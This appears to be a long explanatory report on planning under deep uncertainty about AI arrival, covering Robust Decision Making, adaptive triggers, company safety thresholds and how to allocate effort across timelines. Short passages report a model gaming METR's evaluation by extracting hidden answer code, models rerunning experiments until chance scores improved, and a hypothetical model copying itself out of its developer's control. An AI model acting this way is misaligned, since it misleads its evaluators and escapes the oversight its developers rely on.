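Robust Decision Making (RDM), the RAND method that Mogensen and Thorstad examined, runs a plan through many simulated futures to find the conditions in which it fails. In the usual approach, which RDM's developers call "predict-then-act", people agree on a best estimate of the future and then choose the plan that suits it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running that analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan, often one an organisation has already adopted, and ask which futures would make it fail.

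The idea grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer models of combat. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Britain sent a task force, everyone knew which forces would fight, and there was plenty of time for analysis before they met. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions. In 1993 their colleague Steven Bankes developed that answer into a more rigorous approach called exploratory modelling, which shows what follows from many different sets of assumptions without treating any of them as the right one.

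### From a plan to its weak points

An RDM study begins with a discussion among officials, outside groups and analysts. They list the uncertainties they cannot control, their options and the measures they will use to judge the results. They also need a model of how actions lead to results. They don't have to agree on probabilities.

Suppose a government plans to set up a regulator to license advanced AI (the numbers here are invented). Transformative AI may arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and the regulator may take up to 10 years to become effective. Economic growth is also uncertain. In this model, the plan fails if AI arrives before the regulator is effective and succeeds otherwise. Real models have many more inputs, but analysts use them in the same way.

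The analysts then run the model on 1,000 futures spread evenly across these ranges, and the plan fails in 250 of them. Any such count depends on how the analysts set the ranges. It is more useful to know what the failing futures have in common, and analysts call the search for these shared features scenario discovery.

Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Each future is a point in a space with one axis for each uncertainty. PRIM starts with a box around all the points. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, and repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a small share of the points, so a single poor cut does little damage.

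With slices of 10%, the first cut could remove the 100 futures in which AI takes more than 18 years to arrive. None of these are failures, so the proportion of failures rises from 25% to 27.8%. Removing the futures with the fastest regulators instead would raise it to only 27.5%, because in a few of them AI still arrives before the regulators are ready. A cut based on economic growth would leave it at about 25%. PRIM therefore removes the latest arrivals, and keeps doing so until the box contains only futures in which AI arrives within about ten years. After that, it alternates between removing late arrivals and removing fast regulators.

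Two measures describe each box:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

| Conditions defining the box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 100% | 25% |
| AI arrives within 10 years | 500 | 250 | 100% | 50% |
| AI within 8 years, regulator takes over 2 | 320 | 230 | 92% | 72% |
| AI within 7 years, regulator takes over 3 | 245 | 205 | 82% | 84% |
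| AI within 5 years, regulator takes over 5 | 125 | 125 | 50% | 100% |

Coverage falls as density rises, so the analyst has to trade one against the other. The fourth row is a reasonable compromise. It lets the analyst warn the minister that the plan will probably fail if AI arrives within seven years and the regulator takes more than three years to become effective. This short warning accounts for most of the failures and no longer includes a condition on economic growth.

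Boxes fit poorly when failure depends on how two uncertainties compare. In this example the plan fails when AI arrives first, and the boundary between failure and success is a diagonal line through the cloud of points. If an analyst added the gap between the two dates as an input, a single condition would give 100% coverage and 100% density.

The officials can now consider whether to change the plan. Suppose temporary rules that start immediately would gain 36 points if the future falls in the chosen box and lose 4 points otherwise. The rules are worth adding if the chance of landing in the box is above 10%, because at 10% the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.1 × 36 = 0.9 × 4). This is the same break-even analysis as before, applied to a scenario that the computer found. If the officials add the rules, the analysts run the new plan through all 1,000 futures to check whether the change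 created a weakness elsewhere.

### A water plan and an insurance law

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency is a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues report that in 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 futures that differed in six uncertain factors. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

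Scenario discovery traced the high costs to three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, a fall of at least 3% in how much of it reached the region's aquifers, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than expected. The plan's costs were high only when all three occurred together, so testing them one at a time would have missed the problem.

RAND then tried a version that began with the same actions but added a comparison of projected supply and demand every five years, with corrections if the gap passed a set threshold. It failed in only about 30 futures. The agency chose to go further by recycling more water and storing more of the surplus from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. Adopting every early measure that RAND considered would have eliminated nearly all of them, but would also have been the hardest to carry out. The agency lacked good cost data, so it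 had to weigh failures against a rough ranking of difficulty. All of these failures were simulated, so they don't show how the plan has fared in practice.

Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describe a larger-scale use of the method in water planning. In a 50-year planning study of the Colorado River Basin, published in 2012, analysts worked out the best package of measures for each of many futures. They then built plans that start with the measures found in most of the packages and add others depending on which future comes about.

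An RDM study can also contradict the official forecast. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that Congress would pay nothing to owners of uninsured buildings after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from 0% to 100% of the losses, along with 16 other uncertainties, across thousands of model runs. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost every level of compensation above zero. RAND didn't have to predict what a future Congress would do to show that the official estimates depended on an unlikely assumption about it.

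### Climate policy across 100 models

The water study varied the inputs to one model, but climate economists also disagree about which model to use. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) therefore tested policies in 100 models. Each model combined one of five projections of population, growth and emissions; one of two climate models; one of two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions; and one of five estimates of the economic damage from warming. They calculated the best path of emission cuts for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models. Within each model they averaged over the inputs that had probability distributions, and they applied the regret rule to the disagreement between models.

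The minimax-regret path reaches net-zero CO₂ emissions in 2050. The more usual method, which weights every model equally and maximises average welfare, produced a path that gets there nearly thirty years later. Peak warming under the minimax-regret path averages 2.2°C and does not exceed 2.6°C in any model. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C.

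The rule favours fast cuts because, in the models, emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little. An excess of 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes about four times as much regret as an equal shortfall on average, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases.

The highest regrets come from models in which warming causes lasting harm to economic growth. Rennels and colleagues took the growth effect from a 2015 study by Marshall Burke and others. Extending it over centuries gave absurd results, with cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland gaining thousands of times their normal GDP, so they capped the gains at 500%. The 2050 date therefore depends heavily on a damage estimate whose results they had to cap. They were less able to find high regrets from cutting emissions too fast, because both of their cost estimates come from the same earlier model and differ mainly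 in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon than the world emits.

Part of the thirty-year gap may have little to do with regret. The average regret of path *x* across the models is

(1/100) Σₛ max*ᵧ* *v*(*y*, *s*) − (1/100) Σₛ *v*(*x*, *s*).

The first term is the same for every path, so minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, which is what the equal-weight method does. Yet when Rennels and colleagues ranked their 100 paths by average regret, the winner also reached zero in 2050. The likely explanation is that the ranking included only paths tailored to a single model, whereas the equal-weight path could take any shape and was not in the ranking. To find out how much regret aversion alone would bring the date forward, one would have to optimise the minimax-regret path just as freely.

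The study also fixes each path at the start, so governments in the model never speed up or slow down in response to new information. Its central finding, that uncertainty about damage can be a reason to cut emissions faster, is more secure than the thirty-year figure.

### What exists for AI

So far, people have mostly recommended these methods for AI rather than used them. *Rebooting AI governance*, a LessWrong post, made an early case for using them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that experts who rely on predictions in a fast-changing world can lose the public's trust, and should instead use several models and work out robust solutions with the people affected. His argument is about the whole modern surge in human activity, not AI specifically. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to build scenarios from AGI forecasts instead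 of optimising for a single date. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments deciding which emergency capabilities to pay for.

Governments still tend to write their scenarios by hand. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes one called "Take-Off", in which misaligned systems pose severe risks while safety is neglected in a race to develop AI. Scenarios like this help officials imagine unfamiliar conditions, but a handwritten set can cover only a few combinations of events.

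*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026) shows how quickly possible futures multiply. China might blockade Taiwan to stop chip exports, blockade it to stop imports, or invade. The Taiwanese chip factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact or left idle. These possibilities make twelve combinations, even before including the American and Dutch governments' responses. As of June 2026, Drescher knew of no computational exploratory modelling for AI governance. He proposed a shared model that could generate tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt to test their own plans.

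The closest later work is Gan's (2026) *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how an AI company should divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model starts with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, and assumes a 75% chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI if nothing changes. A regulator wants to move more computing power into safety research, but has to set the shares before finding out how safety research works. The model also limits how much service customers can lose.

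Gan considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works and chooses the shares by minimax regret. In the ten where safety research does not also make AI more capable, the chosen shares bring the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could have achieved with the same options. In the three where it does, this gap, the regret, reaches 5.9 points in the main case. Knowing in advance whether safety research makes AI more capable would reduce the largest regret to zero, but knowing whether it is unproductive would not reduce it at all. On these assumptions, a regulator should investigate the side effects of safety research before trying to measure its productivity.

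Gan acknowledges that robustness across the model's 13 possibilities does not mean low risk. If the danger continues after AI reaches its highest level of capability, the chosen shares leave a 99.25% chance of catastrophe. Regret is small in that case only because the alternatives are nearly as bad.

Gan considers only thirteen possibilities, not thousands, and varies most of the other assumptions one at a time. This would miss combinations like the one that undermined the Californian water plan. A full RDM study would vary many uncertainties together and search for the conditions in which a plan fails. No such study of AI governance seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

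### What if the model is wrong?

Running a model thousands of times does not correct its mistakes. The model in the regulator example assumes that an effective regulator prevents harm. If companies can evade the regulator by training AI in secret, the plan may also fail in many of the 750 futures counted as successes. PRIM could not identify evasion as the cause, because it is not among the model's inputs. The large number of runs might even make officials more confident in the mistaken results.

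This is a bigger problem for AI than for water. Hydrologists have long records and well-understood physics, so they mostly disagree about inputs such as future rainfall. Nobody has a validated model of AI development. The AI Futures Project's surprise in November showed that even a detailed model can miss the pace of progress. Experts also disagree about both the inputs to such models and the relationships inside them.

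RDM's practitioners reply that they do not use models to predict. Lempert and colleagues say that a model maps assumptions to consequences. It can show that a plan fails under certain conditions, and people can then debate whether those conditions are plausible. A planner who refuses to use a computer model still relies on beliefs about how AI develops, but those beliefs are harder for other people to inspect.

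Practitioners also try to prove their own conclusions wrong. In one early RAND study, analysts examined whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for clean technology or use the tax alone. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They kept only futures consistent with the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and picked 1,611 that were as different from one another as possible. Mid-century emissions varied among these by up to a factor of ten. The combination looked more robust, but the analysts had examined only six of the inputs closely, so they had a computer search the others for a future that would overturn the result. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the model, but the search could not test anything the model left out.

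Using several models offers more protection, provided they do not all share the same assumptions. Few such models exist for AI, and Gan's takes its main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts already heavily influence the debate about timelines. Drescher sees a related danger in the proposal for a shared model. Think tanks that plan separately will tend to fail in different circumstances, so one may be ready when another is not. If they all adapt the same model, anything it omits could leave them all unprepared at once. Drescher still thinks the benefits outweigh this risk, and suggests that the think tanks coordinate to limit it.

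The practitioners' reply is much more convincing when a model shows a plan failing than when it shows one succeeding. If experts find a simulated failure believable, they have a reason to change the plan, even if the model is rough. But a plan that succeeds in every run has been tested only against the dangers that somebody thought to include in the model.

For AI, this favours small models of narrow questions, such as whether a regulator can hire enough engineers in time or how long a company could keep operating if chip supplies from Taiwan stopped. The inputs to these models are uncertain, but people broadly agree on how they fit together. Anyone modelling the whole path to transformative AI would have to take sides in the disputes that make the uncertainty deep, or build a separate version for each side, in which case different plans may look robust in different versions.

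## Which decisions can wait for warning signs?

A planner who cannot find one plan that works in every future can postpone part of the choice. RAND did this on a small scale when it added five-yearly checks to the Californian water plan. Adaptive planning applies the same idea to a whole plan. The planner acts now on what cannot wait and prepares other actions without starting them. Someone then watches signposts, indicators of how the world is changing. Each prepared action starts when its signpost reaches a trigger, a value the planner chose in advance.

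Waiting for warning signs can let planners avoid guarding against dangers that never arrive, but only if the warning comes early enough and somebody acts on it. The best-known example is London's plan for rising seas.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, closes them against storm tides. According to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the barrier and the estuary's other defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes.

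Rising seas will eventually overwhelm the Thames Barrier, but nobody knows how soon. Reeder and Ranger report in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that planners thought extreme water levels would most likely rise 0.9 metres by 2100. The planners' deliberately pessimistic upper bound was first 4.2 metres and later 2.7. An improved version of the existing barrier could handle a rise of about 2.3 metres, but the worst case would require a much larger structure. If the planners had chosen between them at the start, they could have wasted billions of pounds or left London exposed.

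The agency's 2012 plan postpones that choice. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes the method. For each danger, the planners choose a measurable indicator and find the threshold at which the present defences stop being good enough. They estimate the lead time, which is how long it takes to plan and build the next defence. They then forecast when the indicator will cross the threshold and subtract the lead time to find when they must decide.

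The thresholds below come from *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), and the deadlines come from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. An "extreme level" is one that the water has a 0.1% chance of reaching in any year.

| Indicator | Threshold | Work to finish first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme level at Southend, near the sea | 5.24 m | Raise downstream defences by 0.3 to 0.6 m | 2040 |
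| Closures of the Thames Barrier | 50 a year on average | Raise upstream defences by 0.5 m | 2050 |
| Extreme level at the Thames Barrier | 6.5 m | Improve or replace the barrier | 2070 |

Engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates, which limits how often the barrier can close. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the barrier open on more high tides.

Work has to be complete when the water reaches a threshold, so it must start while the water is lower:

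trigger level = threshold − (annual rise × lead time).

Sea level at Southend rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. If extreme levels rose at that rate and a new barrier took 30 years, work would have to start when the water was about 11 centimetres below the threshold. At twice the rate, the gap would be 22 centimetres. A planner who used the average rate since 1911, 1.4 millimetres a year, would wait until the gap was only 4 centimetres.

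Meanwhile, the agency keeps its options open. Raising the existing defences is useful whichever barrier it chooses, so cutting the upper bound from 4.2 to 2.7 metres did not change the advice on what to do first. The agency also needs rights to the land for every option until it picks one. This is expensive in a crowded estuary, and Reeder and Ranger acknowledge that flexibility can raise the total cost.

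The Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* summarises the first full update, which brought the decision on the barrier forward from 2050 to 2040 but kept 2070 as the date by which the new defence must be working. The agency moved the decision because it needed more time for planning and approval, not because the sea would reach the threshold sooner. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Planners therefore need to monitor how long their own response will take as well as the danger itself.

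Even the new date may be too late. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke criticises the agency's "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the first barrier took 31 years to complete after the 1953 flood. If the next one also took 31 years after a decision in 2040, it would be finished in 2071, a year late.

### How much warning is enough?

Waiting is safe only if

warning time > decision time + response time.

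Warning time starts when the people responsible learn that a signpost has reached its trigger and ends when the protection has to be working. Decision time includes confirming the evidence and getting approval. Response time is how long the measure takes to carry out. If warning time is shorter than decision time and response time combined, waiting for better evidence can make action useless. Kolt and colleagues give the example of border closures in a pandemic, which are easier to justify early, when little is known, than after the disease has spread too far to contain.

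Suppose a government wants AI companies to secure their data centres so well that no foreign state can steal their models, but plans to order the work only when AI becomes capable enough to justify the expense. METR tracks one relevant warning sign, the length of the tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it has doubled roughly every four months.

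Now suppose that the security must be in place by the time AI can complete 1,000-hour tasks, about six months of full-time work. The government needs 6 months to decide and the companies need 24 months to build, a total of 30. (The 1,000 hours and all the decision and building times here are invented.) Because the signpost grows by doubling, the planner has to divide where the Thames planners subtract:

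trigger = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

Thirty months contain 7.5 doublings, so the trigger is 1,000 ÷ 2^7.5, or about 5.5 hours. The best models passed that level in 2025, so on these assumptions the government can no longer wait for a signal before starting.

If the government agreed the standards and funding in advance, and companies did the slowest building work now, the decision might take 2 months and the rest of the work 8 months. The trigger would then rise to about 177 hours, or a little over four working weeks, and it would make sense to wait for it before taking the remaining, most disruptive measures. But if AI began to improve twice as fast, the trigger would fall by more than four-fifths, to 31 hours. By comparison, doubling the rate of sea-level rise moves the Thames trigger by 11 centimetres.

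AI development could plausibly accelerate, which would shorten the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A deliberate slowdown would lengthen the warning.

Many measures include slow work that has to start before warning signs appear, even if the rest can wait for them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments use observed job losses and wage changes to guide their help for workers, but start building the retraining programmes and benefit systems now, since these take years of legislation and administration.

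### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues also propose two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AI will advance slowly. One is AI completing software projects that last several weeks without human help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Neither trigger starts a particular action, and the authors warn later in their review against treating such indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They say this is partly because thresholds are hard to choose in advance and people dispute what each one means when AI reaches it.

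This history is weaker evidence against triggers than it may seem, because governments had not promised to do anything if AI passed a law exam. A milestone with no action attached is easy to ignore, and RAND's two triggers have the same weakness.

Whether AI can complete a multiweek project depends on what counts as success. METR's measure requires success in only half of attempts, which may be too low a bar for a government deciding whether AI can work alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard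 the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. An official who checks only whether code runs could therefore conclude that AI has reached the trigger well before an official who requires sound judgment would.

The evidence on research automation is also mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 could invent a better method for training AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

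Both models also repeated near-identical experiments until chance produced better scores. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still did not fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although progress has been exceptionally fast.

This is compatible with the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without being able to run a whole project. A planner who watches only the share of research that AI has automated may miss a large increase in the speed of research.

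That share also depends on whether one counts tasks or the time they take. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Suppose AI fully automated 36 of 60 tasks, but those tasks had taken up only 30% of researchers' time (invented figures). AI would have passed RAND's trigger by number of tasks (60%) but not by time (30%).

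### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear internal triggers and named bodies to make the decisions.

Anthropic used such a policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of the policy's thresholds concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security against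 theft of the model.

In effect, Anthropic acted because it lacked proof of safety, without waiting for proof of danger. It could act quickly because it had already prepared the safeguards, which were also a fairly small burden compared with the possible harm. Suppose applying safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit and leaving them out when they are needed causes a loss of 50 (invented figures). They are worth applying if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If the response were instead a long halt in development, with a loss of 20 units, the chance would have to exceed 40%. The 2025 decision is therefore only weak evidence that a company would accept a much more burdensome response when its tests were unclear.

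Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic will report its progress toward them. The new policy makes the company's reasoning easier to inspect but gives outsiders less assurance about what will happen at a particular threshold.

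### How triggers fail

Even when a policy specifies an action, a test may not show whether to take it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If the policy's threshold for action lies between the results with and without cheating, whether the action is taken depends on the scoring rule.

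The usual reply is to add a safety buffer. Ramsbottom and Reeder draw a band of uncertainty around the forecast sea level and decide early enough to allow for it. An AI planner could similarly act when the highest credible test result reaches the trigger. This will cause more false alarms, which, as Mengesha points out, damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. Large buffers are therefore easiest to sustain when the response takes few resources or can be reversed.

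Some progress is also hidden from the people who need the warning. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, but companies can use stronger ones internally. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report because the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave governments with less evidence to act on. Any delay in learning about progress has to be added to the lead time. If officials in the data-centre example learned of progress three months late, their 10-month response would effectively take 13, and they would have to lower the trigger from 177 hours to about 105.

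Sarma and colleagues want companies to track how far AI automates their research in a standard format that they could share if coordination became necessary, but expect individual companies to be reluctant because they compete with each other. The companies also judge their own results. The documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for AI research as "not reached", and FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. This forecast is about what Google will report, so it would be a poor guide to the underlying danger if the company had reasons to delay reporting.

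Companies can also change a threshold as they approach it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. This would protect a careful company from losing ground, but it would also let the least careful company weaken everyone's standards.

Changing a threshold is not suspicious in itself. The Thames planners originally assumed a limit of 70 barrier closures a year and later tightened it to 50, at a time when closures averaged only about five a year. It is more concerning when a company relaxes a threshold just as complying with it becomes expensive.

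Finally, a trigger may be reached before anyone has prepared a response. Mengesha argues that companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations should coordinate if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, leaving it unclear how dangerous the situation is. Kolt and colleagues found a related gap in law, where major AI rules allow for amendment but do not specify what evidence should prompt it. The researchers accept, however, that rules cannot anticipate everything.

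### Can others be made to act?

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public bodies adopt "if-then" rules, under which certain abilities or incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Mengesha proposes coordinating such rules between organisations through a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for these crises, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

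Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know where the danger threshold was, their contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. A registry would show each participant what the others intended to do, though it would not remove uncertainty about the threshold. Some of its contents could remain confidential.

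Companies may still resist, because a detailed plan limits their freedom and reveals their bargaining position. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources or government contracts. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when a model reached their own trigger. The bond could make them more likely to keep their promises, but it would also give them a reason to dispute any test showing that a model had reached the trigger. Regulators could reduce that problem by following the logic of Anthropic's 2025 decision and taking the bond unless the company acted or showed that its model had not reached the trigger.

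A registry could shorten decision time considerably, because the participants would do most of their arguing before the crisis. It would do much less to speed up building secure data centres or training inspectors, so governments and companies that expect to need them soon after a warning have to start before it comes.

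## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

Projects that have to start before any warning compete for the same money and people. A government can fund secure data centres now, which matter most if transformative AI arrives within a few years, or it can fund universities to train inspectors, who will be useful only if it arrives later. The government will probably want some of both and has to decide how much of each.

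### Hedging on an early date or betting on it

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that planners should spread their effort across the whole range of credible dates. He rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to last until it is too late for all but the bluntest responses. He also rejects planning for a conveniently late date, which he compares to a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

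Society is least prepared for AI that comes soon, so Ord would give early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He calls this hedging. Betting on early arrival means acting as if the early date were certain and neglecting later ones. As an invented example, if early arrival had a 20% chance, giving it 40% of a budget would be a hedge and giving it 95% would be a bet. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and he suspects that some are now betting, though he isn't sure because nobody can see the full portfolio of work.

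A bet on early arrival leaves out work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, writing a book or building an organisation. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance was barely a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. These successes were picked in hindsight, but they show how much slow work can achieve.

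Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have real influence, and put the chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. More generally, suppose a slow project is worth *m* times as much as a quick one if it finishes in time and nothing if it doesn't, and let *q* be the chance that AI arrives first. If the quick project is worth the same whenever AI arrives, the slow one is better when

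*m* > 1 / (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 20%, the slow project needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable. But Ord acknowledges that quick work may also be worth more in an early world, because so few people are doing it. If it is worth *k* times as much there, the condition becomes

*m* > 1 + *kq* / (1 − *q*).

With *k* = 3, the slow project must be 1.75 times as valuable when *q* is 20%, and 5.5 times as valuable when *q* is 60%. Someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project's November forecast would use a *q* well above Ord's 20%, and should be much more selective about slow projects.

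In a summer interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value and still easily be the better choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Few people face such a large difference between their options. The essay's more modest guess is that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI arriving first.

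### What effort is worth at each date

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares the leverage of three timelines, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Let *P* be the probability that humanity avoids a takeover by AI, and *V* the value of the future if it does. A small improvement in either adds value in one of two ways:

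takeover impact = Δ*P* × *V*

trajectory impact = *P* × Δ*V*

Research that makes AI systems less likely to seize control has takeover impact. Preventing a coup by people who use AI has trajectory impact, because it improves a future where humans have kept control. Many projects have both kinds of impact, but the note treats them separately for simplicity.

People who argue for concentrating on early arrival usually look only at Δ*P*. They say the danger is greater if AI arrives early and fewer people are working on it, so each person can reduce it more. Taylor and MacAskill reply that *V* also varies with the date, and each estimated it by multiplying four probabilities. Every row in the table is conditional on AI not having taken over and on the world having avoided the failures in the rows above.

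| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other global catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
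| Product (*V*) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor values the future 1.29 times as highly with arrival in 2035 as with arrival in 2027, and MacAskill 1.54 times as highly, so they judge it 30% to 50% more valuable on the medium timeline. They disagree by a factor of four or five about how good the future will be, but only the ratio between the 2035 and 2027 values matters for choosing between dates.

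Both expect AI to improve more gradually if it arrives in 2035. Institutions would have more warning, eight more years of research, and a better chance of stopping a small group from seizing power. By 2045, other changes outweigh these gains. China is more likely to lead, which they think makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and the world spends more years exposed to war and engineered pandemics before it has the technology to prevent them. They estimate that *V* is 55% to 90% higher in 2035 than in 2045. The top of that range looks too high, because Taylor's published inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. Using 0.16 would lower it to about 75%.

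A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 one only if they could reduce the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because there are too few trained people to hire for them to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a short time. On a longer timeline, they could build organisations and perhaps pay for human-level AI researchers working under human control. For trajectory impact, the note tentatively favours dates ten or more years away, since humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover and *P* is therefore higher.

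All of these inputs are judgements, and Taylor calls their own figures in three of the four rows "illegible guesses". Both authors had expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, and they say that short timelines could easily have come first if they had done the exercise on another day. The exercise remains useful mainly as a reminder to multiply by *V*.

The note is also from January. Evidence from Anthropic has since made early arrival more probable, but probability is separate from leverage. The 2027 scenario now has barely a year left, so a new grant that needs two years to produce anything has no leverage in it.

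### Neglected worlds and winnable ones

Neglect is only one reason to favour work on early arrival. People can also target the near future better, because they know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to be involved. Preparing for early arrival also preserves option value, the freedom to change course later. If AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, a team that prepared for early arrival can turn to slower projects, but a team that spent the 2020s on slow projects can't go back and prepare if AI comes in 2029.

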